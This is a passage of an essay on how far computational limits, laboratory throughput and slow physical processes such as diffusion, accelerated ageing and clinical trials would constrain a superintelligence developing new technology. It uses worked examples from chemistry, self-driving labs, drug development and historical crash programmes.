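In chemistry, calculations can still be hard even though the laws are settled. Physicists have had the basic equation for electrons in molecules since 1926, but electrons repel each other, so the position of each depends on the positions of all the others. Storing the state of the ten electrons in a water molecule on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, would take 10³⁰ numbers.

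Chemists mostly use one of three methods:

- *Density functional theory*, or DFT, works with the overall density of electrons at each point. An exact formula for the energy exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so chemists use approximations.
- *Coupled cluster* methods track how electrons avoid each other in small groups. The standard version, CCSD(T), is usually accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole for ordinary small molecules.
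- The *exact solution* includes every way of distributing the electrons among a chosen set of orbitals, which are the states that single electrons can occupy. For n electrons in n orbitals, with half of them spinning each way, there are (n choose n/2)² arrangements. That is about 64,000 for ten electrons and 34 billion for twenty.

Suppose each method takes an hour for a molecule with ten electrons. The hour is only for comparison, as a real calculation of this size is much quicker. Doubling the molecule has very different effects:

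| Method | Cost for size N | 10 electrons | 20 electrons | 40 electrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | N³ | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 1 hour | 5 days | nearly 2 years |
| Exact solution | exponential | 1 hour | 61 years | 3 × 10¹³ years |

A thousand times more computing power would let DFT handle a system ten times larger. With CCSD(T) the system could be only 2.7 times larger, and an exact solution could include only five or six more electrons. Running more copies of an AI, or running them faster, would therefore do little to extend the accurate methods to larger systems. Better methods can help a great deal. For example, electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, and in 2013 chemists in Germany used this to run an approximate coupled cluster calculation on a small protein of more than 600 atoms. A superintelligence would probably find more such shortcuts.

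Accuracy matters because reaction speeds are very sensitive to energy. If a calculation gets the energy barrier of a reaction wrong by 1 kilocalorie per mole, the predicted speed at room temperature is off by a factor of five. With an error of 3 kilocalories per mole, which is common for DFT, the factor is about 160. Simple versions of DFT also miss most of the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which is a problem for simulating nanomachines.

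Some calculations may have no shortcut. Even someone who knows the exact rules of a system may have to follow them step by step to find out what the system will do. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*.

### Learned shortcuts

A machine-learning model can learn from solved examples and estimate the answer for a new molecule without solving the equations each time. In 2025 Meta and several partners, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Producing it took some six billion processor-hours, or almost 700,000 years on a single processor. Models trained on such data can produce answers close to DFT's about 10,000 times faster.

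These models also learn DFT's mistakes. Microsoft's Skala, from the same year, uses machine learning to improve DFT itself. Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of energies computed with more accurate but slower methods, and it predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. But the slower methods can produce this training data only for small molecules, so researchers still have to check predictions for large molecules and unusual materials against measurements.

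A model can also predict well without having learned the underlying law. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. This matters for new technology because such a model is most likely to fail on a device unlike anything in its training data.

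### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes. Simulating this folding from physics is possible but very slow, because each step covers only about two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating one thousandth of a second takes about 500 billion steps, and many proteins take longer than that to fold.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided the problem by predicting a protein's final shape directly. In a blind competition, its typical error for the backbone was about the width of an atom. Yudkowsky has since cited protein structure prediction as a problem that people wrongly expected to be too hard even for a superintelligence.

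DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists have been filling since 1971. They found most of these by growing crystals of a protein and measuring how they scatter X-rays. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, repeating the work would cost $17 billion. AlphaFold 2 also compares a protein with related ones from other species, and it becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 of them. It predicts in minutes a structure that could take years to find by experiment. It can do this only because people had already done so many of these experiments, and nobody has a comparable archive of molecular machines.

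The 2022 forum post *Contra EY* argues that an AI would still need decades of laboratory work before it could design tiny factories out of proteins, partly because AlphaFold couldn't predict how proteins combine with each other or with other molecules. Newer versions can do much of this. A better objection, made in a reply to the post, is that an AI could avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict and build from many simple, predictable parts. A designer doesn't need to understand every protein, just as a bridge builder doesn't need to predict how every heap of stones would behave.

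Protein design shows how much AI can reduce the number of experiments needed. In 2023 Watson and colleagues used an AI system called RFdiffusion to design proteins that stick to a chosen target. About 19 per cent of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of earlier methods. At that rate, a laboratory needs to test 15 designs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At a hundredth of that rate, it would need to test about 1,600. Testing fewer designs saves a lot of material and equipment, but making and testing a batch of 15 takes about as long as it did before, and the researchers still had to test their designs to learn which ones worked.

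### Mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

Mathematics shows what AI can do when a computer can check the result. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), this took dozens of agents 24 days. Human experts had taken six years, finishing in 2012, to do the same for one theorem from the classification, whose proof is about 250 pages long.

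In both cases people had already found the proof. AI also produces new mathematics, and in October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A failure rate of about 90% matters little when each attempt uses only computing time, but it would be very expensive if each attempt required building a new machine.

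These results do carry over to some engineering. Software and the logic of computer chips are mathematical objects, so AI can prove that a design does what its specification requires. New mathematics can also make simulation faster. The usual way of running DFT depends on operations with large matrices, and OpenAI proved in November that the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows as the 2.25th power of their size. In principle, doubling the size of a molecule would then make the calculation take just under five times as many operations, instead of eight. Earlier methods of this kind were too complicated to save time on matrices of practical size, so the benefit may stay theoretical.

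AI is already good at physics problems with known answers. When physicists from Yale and elsewhere looked at 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong, they found only 12 real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). This is much weaker evidence that AI can discover unknown facts. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to the expectation that AI will solve physics next, after mathematics. Quantum gravity is a different kind of problem because physicists have to find out which axioms describe the world, whereas mathematicians may choose any consistent set. Its effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than today's largest particle collider can reach.

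### Checking what someone has built

The Hubble Space Telescope had a good design, but the manufacturer polished its 2.4-metre main mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, leaving the edge about two thousandths of a millimetre too flat. This happened because a lens in the device that guided the polishing was 1.3 millimetres out of place. NASA discovered the problem only after launching the telescope in 1990, and astronauts fitted correcting optics in 1993.

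Thinking about the design could not have revealed this, because the error was in one particular device in one factory. Better thinking about the measurements would have revealed it, since two simpler instruments had shown that something was wrong with the mirror, but the manufacturer trusted the more precise device. A careful AI would probably have noticed the disagreement and asked for another test.

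An AI can also choose designs that tolerate mistakes. If a machine has 1,000 essential parts and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being faulty, only 37 per cent of the machines will work. If every part has an independent spare that can take over, 99.9 per cent will. The designer still has to know how often the parts fail and whether a part and its spare can fail for the same reason. For a new kind of part, that requires making some and testing them.

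## How many experiments laboratories can run

When thinking can't replace a test, progress depends on *experimental throughput*, the number of physical tests that laboratories can complete in a given time. In most experimental work, someone proposes a test, prepares the materials, runs the test, measures the result, and interprets it to help choose the next test. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software and robots do most of this work.

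In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents and other chemicals instead of in living cells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 looked for cheaper mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots made and tested them. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe who did what:

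| Step | AI and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts | Set the goal and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested |
| Prepare | Robots dispensed the liquids into plates with 384 small wells | Made the cell extract, prepared the stock solutions and loaded the machines |
| Run | Incubators kept the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours | Very little |
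| Measure | A plate reader measured how brightly the protein glowed | Retested some of the best mixtures by hand in larger tubes |
| Interpret | GPT-5 analysed the data and wrote down new hypotheses | Guided its final summary and checked it |

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. Here, software checked each design before the robots used it, and only two of 480 plates had serious design errors. On one, every well contained only glucose and ribose. AI also needs more than textbook knowledge for this work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which answering questions about a field well did not reliably mean competence in the laboratory.

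### Tests that can run together and tests that can't

Suppose one experimental cycle takes two weeks. With enough equipment, laboratories can run 1,000 tests in a single cycle if none depends on another's result. But a project that needs 20 cycles, each depending on the result of the one before, takes 40 weeks (its *serial time*), however many laboratories there are.

Extra laboratories save time only until all the tests in a round fit into a single two-week cycle. If each of the 20 rounds consists of 50 tests, a laboratory that can run ten tests at once needs 200 weeks. Five such laboratories need 40 weeks, and adding more would not reduce that time.

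Spare capacity can sometimes reduce the number of rounds, though. Suppose an engineer wants to know the highest temperature that a new part survives, and there are 1,000 possible answers. With one test per round, the best plan is to test the middle of the range and discard half of it each time. With nine tests per round, the engineer can discard nine tenths of it:

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
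|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 weeks |

The first few extra tests save most of the time. Going from two rounds to one saves only two weeks and takes 937 more tests.

If several ingredients affect each other and each can be used in ten different amounts, every additional ingredient multiplies the number of combinations by ten. A laboratory that runs a thousand times as many tests can therefore fully cover only three more ingredients. GPT-5 and laboratory robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, enough to cover every combination of four ingredients. With 36 million tests they could have covered seven, but the mixtures drew on more than twenty.

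### Choosing better tests

Self-driving laboratories usually choose their experiments by *Bayesian optimisation*. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the outcome of each possible test and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then picks tests that look likely to succeed or to improve the model a lot.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured how much it helps to have software choose which tests to run. It defines the *acceleration factor* as the number of tests a comparison method needs, divided by the number the software needs to get an equally good result. The median was 6, and the factor tended to be higher when there were more quantities to adjust. Someone who picks materials at random needs 69 tests for an even chance of finding one in the best 1 per cent.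 At the median factor, the software would need about 12.

The software was usually compared with random choice. Chemists don't choose at random, so its advantage over a good chemist is probably smaller. The factor also measures the reduction in tests, not in rounds of testing. If each test takes two weeks, as in the example, software that picks its 12 tests one at a time needs 24 weeks, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run all 69 random tests in two weeks. An AI with many laboratories should choose tests in batches, even if some prove unnecessary.

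AI can also save rounds of experiments by explaining failures. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran an automated system for making materials. They tried some conditions that they expected to fail, to test their explanations. A correct explanation can rule out many other tests at once, and finding one depends mainly on how well the AI thinks.

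### GNoME and A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind presented GNoME, an AI system that had proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them would be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found little evidence that its candidates were new, credible and useful all at once.

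On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners published results from A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented the lab as a way for experiments to catch up with computer predictions. Chemistry World reported that A-Lab had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. That rate was well below the 100 to 200 samples a day advertised in Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023).

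Other chemists soon doubted that the compounds were new. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of them were, as Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a real crystal two elements may share the same positions at random, which makes it a different material. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

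The A-Lab team's 2026 *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team reanalyzed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. So the robots probably made most of their targets, at least if disordered versions count. The problem was in interpreting the data, and running more tests would not have fixed it.

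Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly so. Only four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before. Other teams' results range from none out of 15 to 15 out of 16. The team with 15 successes chose its targets from a single, well-understood family of compounds, which may explain its success. At the Florida team's rate, 15 successes would take about 128 attempts.

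More laboratories would help to check lists of predicted materials, because the tests don't depend on each other. Each of the large databases contains roughly 100,000 compounds predicted to be stable. A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days, so it would need about 80 years to try 100,000, while a thousand A-Labs could do it in a month. But automation has not yet considerably changed the overall rate at which chemists discover and make materials, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026).

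### AI-run laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Robots can run far more experiments than people can. *Infrastructure First* (2026) estimates that people who make organic compounds by hand rarely run more than about ten reactions a day, and cites an automated system that can make up to 6,048 thin films a day. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

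Results have improved less than the number of experiments has grown. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tested about 200 mixtures a day for six months and cut the cost of making a fluorescent protein by 40 per cent, from $698 per gram with the best published recipe to $422. The yield rose by 27 per cent. People deserve some of the credit, because they improved the DNA and the cell extract halfway through. They also gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. The results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made only six in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

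The schedule of this experiment supports the expectation that AI will speed up research. The experiment had six rounds, each using the results of the one before. Six 20-hour incubations add up to five days, but the experiment took six months, so most of that time must have gone on other things, such as waiting for machines and improving the ingredients. The last three rounds took two months. An AI that organised the work better, with enough machines to process each whole round at once, might have finished in a few weeks without shortening the incubations.

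Less time could be saved at a newer version of A-Lab, built for materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made and tested 352 lithium compounds for batteries in 53 days, fewer than seven a day. Robots spent about 76 minutes on each sample, but heating took 21 hours. The two furnaces hold six samples each, so they could heat at most 14 a day. More furnaces would raise the laboratory's limit to at most about 39 a day, because grinding each sample and preparing it for X-rays takes 37 minutes. People still sealed the samples under plastic film by hand before the X-ray measurement.

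AI agents proposed most of these compounds. Fei and colleagues report that the agents' success rate quadrupled, from one of the first 75 (1.33 per cent) to four of the last 75 (5.33 per cent). Even if the agents had learned nothing, there would be a nearly one in five chance that at least four of the five successes fell in the last group. None of the 77 samples that people designed at the start succeeded, but people had chosen them partly to test the equipment.

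The largest gain over conventional work comes from a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours and that the search took five weeks instead of 60. The 60 weeks are an estimate, since nobody ran the conventional search. Scientists also edited the AI's model by hand to add what they knew about the chemistry. Even if the estimate is right, the whole search went twelve times faster, much less than the hundredfold speedup that A-Lab reports for the experiments themselves.

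### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people overcoming a bottleneck, and *If Anyone Builds It* places most of the mapping in the project's final two years. The project did speed up enormously, but earlier than that. In a 2001 paper in *Nature*, its scientists reported that they had gone from about 10 per cent of the sequence to more than 90 per cent in roughly fifteen months. This fast phase began about nine years after the project started and was over by June 2000, when they announced the draft, almost three years before the project officially ended in April 2003. The 2003 sequence covered about 92 per cent of the genome, and scientists published the first complete one in 2022. The missing parts were mostly long repetitive stretches, which the machines of the time could not put in order, no matter how many were running.

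Laboratories could read the rest of the genome faster by using more machines. Each machine read fragments of several hundred letters, and hardly any fragment had to wait for the result of another, so twice as many machines could read about twice as many fragments. But engineers first had to develop faster machines, and laboratories had to learn to use them on a large scale. AI could probably have shortened that stage, though it's unclear from the project's history by how much.

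### A thousand times as many laboratories

Money would not be the main obstacle to building a thousand A-Labs. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* prices the original at $2 million, so a thousand would cost about $2 billion, less than a single large data centre. At 600 square feet each, they would need 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres). Huerta and colleagues describe an automated laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that fits more than 80 major instruments into a tenth of that space.

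Building and staffing laboratories is harder. *Must Go Faster* (Ball 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, said that a self-driving laboratory takes years to build. Specialists have to connect instruments that were not designed to work together, and much of what they know is not written down.

In November 2026 Aspuru-Guzik's group showed that AI can take over some of this work. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a simulated copy of a laboratory from photographs and equipment data, develop the robots' movements in the simulation, and then correct those movements on the real machines. For one existing chemistry system, the agents built the simulated copy and a model of its 28 liquid channels in about 90 minutes. In another test, the agents designed a missing holder for sample bottles, made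 it on a 3D printer and had a robot install it.

The agents reasoned too slowly to guide a chemical experiment as it ran, so they saved each successful procedure as an ordinary program. Faster AI would help. Other laboratories could copy such a program at almost no cost, though they would have to check that it worked on their own equipment. People still had to step in, for instance to work out how deep a needle should go when the camera couldn't show it. The group has tested its largest design, which moves samples between the floors of a building, only in simulation.

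*Reagents*, the chemicals that tests use up, become a problem once robots do the work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* calls their cost the limiting factor when laboratories run thousands of reactions. The GPT-5 experiment ran nearly 150,000 reactions of 20 microlitres each, or about three litres. A thousand times as many would fill 3,000 litres, a quarter of it cell extract. Ginkgo made the extract for the original experiment from bacteria grown in five-litre vessels. A larger fermentation plant could supply enough, but the larger experiment would also need more than half a million plastic plates. Smaller reactions would save material, although in the GPT-5 experiment the same mixtures gave much lower yields in small wells than in tubes, probably because they got less oxygen.

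The supply of instruments depends on how fast factories can make them. Manufacturers already sell pipetting robots and small furnaces in large numbers, and both are fairly simple. But some tests need a chip factory, a particle accelerator or a rocket launch, and a thousandfold increase in those would mean building a thousand facilities that are among the most complicated ever built.

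## Physical processes that take a fixed time

More furnaces would let the newer A-Lab heat more samples at once, but each sample would still need 21 hours of heating. Many other steps in making and testing things also involve waiting, whether for crystals to grow, concrete to harden, metal to crack or rust, or animals to age. Engineers can speed up some of these processes enormously and others hardly at all.

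### Diffusion and size

*Diffusion* is the spreading of atoms or molecules through their own random motion. A randomly moving molecule often goes back the way it came, so the time t that it needs to cover a distance L grows with the square of the distance:

t ≈ L² / D

D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how easily a substance spreads through a given material. For a small molecule in still water it is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, which gives these times:

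| Distance | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 28 hours |
| 1 millimetre | 17 minutes |
| 1 micrometre | 1 thousandth of a second |

A micrometre is 10,000 times shorter than a centimetre, so diffusion across it is 100 million times faster. This supports the claim that tests on molecular machines could be very fast. But small size doesn't speed up every step. The tiny drops in the GPT-5 experiment usually spent 20 hours in the incubator, because the mixture makes protein slowly. People or robots also have to prepare each sample and measure it with instruments of ordinary size.

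Heat spreads through solids by the same rule, so large objects cool slowly. Concrete warms up as it hardens, and the engineers of the Hoover Dam calculated that the dam would take more than a century to cool if they poured it in one piece. They poured it in blocks and ran cold water through pipes inside them, and the concrete cooled in less than two years. Heat moved through the concrete no faster than before, but it had a shorter distance to travel. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find many shortcuts like this.

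### Growth, hardening and wear

Manufacturers pull the silicon crystals for computer chips out of molten silicon at about a millimetre per minute. If they pull much faster, the heat can't escape in time and the crystal grows badly. A two-metre crystal therefore takes about 33 hours, a small part of the months a chip spends in production.

Heat makes concrete harden faster. Builders usually judge its strength after 28 days, but steam can make a concrete beam strong enough to lift out of its mould within a day. Heating also has a limit, because concrete that gets hotter than about 70 °C while it hardens may expand and crack years later.

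Metal parts can crack after many small loads, which engineers call *fatigue*. Fatigue depends mostly on the number of loads, so testers can apply them faster than they would occur in use. At 50 loads per second, 100 million of them take about three weeks, as the statisticians Escobar and Meeker (2007) explain. Ultrasonic machines that apply 20,000 per second take less than an hour and a half. Some very small parts can vibrate a million times per second and reach 100 million cycles in under two minutes. But rapid bending heats the metal, and the heat can change when it breaks. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overstate how many copies they last for in normal use.

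There are fewer ways to shorten experiments on living things. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, but human cells in a dish need about a day, and a mouse lives for two or three years. A laboratory can test a life-extending drug on a thousand mice at once and still has to wait years to see whether they live longer. It could look for early signs of ageing instead, but only after someone has shown that those signs predict how long a treated animal will live.

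### Ageing in an oven

Corrosion and many other chemical changes speed up with temperature, so manufacturers heat products to find out how long they will last. The standard formula, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius, gives the factor by which a test speeds up ageing:

factor = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the *activation energy*, roughly the energy barrier atoms must overcome for the change to happen. With E = 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, a part ages about 78 times faster at 125 °C than at 55 °C, so ten years of aging at 55 °C takes about 47 days at 125 °C.

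Chipmakers routinely use heat to speed up aging in reliability tests. Texas Instruments lists a standard test of 1,000 hours at 125 °C and a newer one of 300 hours at 150 °C. Using the acceleration factors in Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations*, each test corresponds to almost nine years of use at 55 °C.

The result depends heavily on E, which according to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, typically lies between about 0.3 and 1.5 electronvolts. For the same two temperatures:

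| Activation energy (electronvolts) | Speedup | Time to simulate ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 | 22 | 163 days |
| 0.7 | 78 | 47 days |
| 1.0 | 500 | 7 days |

The calculation works only if heat causes the same failures that would happen anyway, just sooner. NIST warns that heat speeds up each type of failure by a different amount. Suppose a chip can fail in two ways, with activation energies of 0.7 eV and 0.3 eV. Spending 47 days at 125 °C is equivalent to ten years of ageing for the first but only ten months for the second, so the chip could pass the test and then fail the second way in its second year of use.

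Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. A chicken egg hatches after three weeks at about 38 °C, but boiling it kills the embryo. In a test that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers ran light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. Under the harshest combination, the diodes failed in a new way. When the engineers included those results in their calculations, they got physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

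Escobar and Meeker quote a specialist, Evans, who considered a speedup of ten reasonable and dismissed much larger ones as mostly "figments of the imagination". Chipmakers can justify a speedup of 78 because they have decades of experience with how chips fail. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine. At a speedup of ten, simulating ten years of operation takes a year. An AI that understood the chemistry better could justify a higher speedup, or notice damage long before the part failed. Testing more parts would help less. A thousand parts running at normal speed for a year add up to a thousand years of operation, but if they all wear out in their eighth year, the test won't reveal it.

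### Clinical trials

Drug testing is the best-documented example of slow experiments. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
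| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| 3 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe in many people? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Even at their longest, these times add up to less than seven years. But the whole process took a median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers.

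Much of the difference is time spent waiting. The IQVIA Institute, IQVIA's research arm, estimated in 2025 that the gaps between trials typically total 17 months, and its *Global R&D Trends 2026* found that the gaps had grown by another three months. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that the time taken to enrol patients also rose, from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025.

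The ten years include the time a drug needs to act in the body, but this can take less time than regulatory review. In a trial of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, 35 per cent of patients had completely clear skin by week 16, compared with 14 per cent of those on an older drug, and the difference began to show after about eight weeks. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reported in September that the FDA had begun a priority review, which is faster than a standard one, and would decide in mid-March 2027, about six months later.

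Regulators also usually want to see some patients take a drug for a year if it is meant for long-term use, because some side effects appear late. If companies could recruit instantly, leave no gaps between phases and get an immediate decision, such a drug might need two months for Phase 1, four for Phase 2 and a year for Phase 3. On this rough estimate, the trials would take a year and a half, nearly seven times faster than today's median. A drug to prevent dementia would take much longer, because the disease develops over many years.

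AI has already shortened the work before the trials. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target in the body and a molecule for treating a disease that scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts this stage at about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. If ten years of trials and review follow, the total falls from about 14.5 years to 11.5, which makes the whole process only about 1.3 times as fast.

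Drugs from AI companies also do better in Phase 1. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a count in which 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 but only four of ten in Phase 2, about the usual rate. With ten drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be from about 12 to 74 per cent. Roland (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer data in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. AI-assisted drugs at small companies had a Phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent, well above that of similar companies without AI, but the Phase 2 rates were about the same. He found no effect yet on the overall speed of development.

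*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers the explanation that Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on facts about the disease that perhaps nobody knows yet. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* suggests that the Phase 1 results may also be due to most AI companies choosing well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely.

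No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. Zasocitinib is the closest, but people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Others have failed, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI's help and that never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

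### The Covid-19 vaccines

*Contra EY* bases its forecast of decades partly on long delays in past technologies, such as the 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft and at least 30 for LED lighting. But for much of that time, few people were working on these technologies, and they had little money. Crash programmes are a better guide to how fast people can develop a technology when a government pays for almost anything that might help.

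Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health then went from genome to authorised vaccine in 342 days:

| Step | Finished | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 13 January | 2 days |
| Make and check the first batch | 24 February | 6 weeks |
| Prepare the first trial | 16 March | 3 weeks |
| Run early trials | 27 July | 19 weeks |
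| Run the large trial until its first results | 16 November | 16 weeks |
| Collect more safety data and get authorisation | 18 December | 5 weeks |

The design took less than 1 per cent of the time, so an AI that did it instantly would have saved two days. The design was this fast because researchers had spent years working on messenger RNA and related viruses. AI might have shortened that earlier work considerably.

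Money shortened the later steps. Companies overlapped phases and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, as IntuitionLabs notes. The US government paid for much of this work, so a company would not go bankrupt if its vaccine failed. The previous record for the fastest vaccine development, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years.

The large trial included a six-week wait that no amount of money could remove, because volunteers got two injections four weeks apart and the researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second. The researchers spent the rest of the time enrolling 30,000 people and waiting for enough of them to catch the virus. Twice as many volunteers would have produced the same number of infections in about half the time. Infecting volunteers deliberately could have been faster still, but nobody did this in 2020, largely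 for ethical reasons.

Starting the large trial as soon as the first batch was ready would have saved another five months. It would also have meant giving 30,000 people a vaccine that nobody had tested in humans. Even then, the programme would have taken about six months.

Covid-19 was also a fairly easy target for a vaccine. Most people recover from it, so researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the virus. Researchers identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine for it, despite decades of well-funded work.

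### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent most of its time and money producing enriched uranium and plutonium. The US Army took over the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project had spent roughly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 84 per cent of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went on Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs.

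The Manhattan Project saved time by building plants for three ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors for making plutonium, before anyone knew which would work best. The uranium bomb's designers were confident enough in their calculations to skip a full test before the attack on Hiroshima, but they still had to wait for the uranium. The rest of the bomb was ready in May 1945, and workers finished the last uranium parts in late July.

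Better thinking would have helped more with plutonium. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors released too many stray neutrons for the planned bomb, so it had to switch to a much harder design. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this possibility in 1943. An AI might have taken the warning more seriously and changed the design a year earlier. But Hanford delivered its first plutonium only in February 1945, so the first bomb test could have come at most a few months sooner.

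Hanford's first reactor also shut down on its own soon after it started, because one of its waste products absorbed neutrons. DuPont's engineers, who built it, had included about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and loading these with uranium solved the problem. Like the switch on the first GPS satellite, the extra channels took extra work in advance but saved the engineers from rebuilding.

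### The price of speed

Economists have tried to measure how much more a project costs when a company hurries. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) estimated this for 29 new products. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, did the same for 20 projects that set up factories abroad with US technology. He found that saving time raised costs more steeply in large projects and in projects whose technology nobody had used commercially before. A Dyson swarm and the first molecular assembler would both be large projects with technology of that kind.

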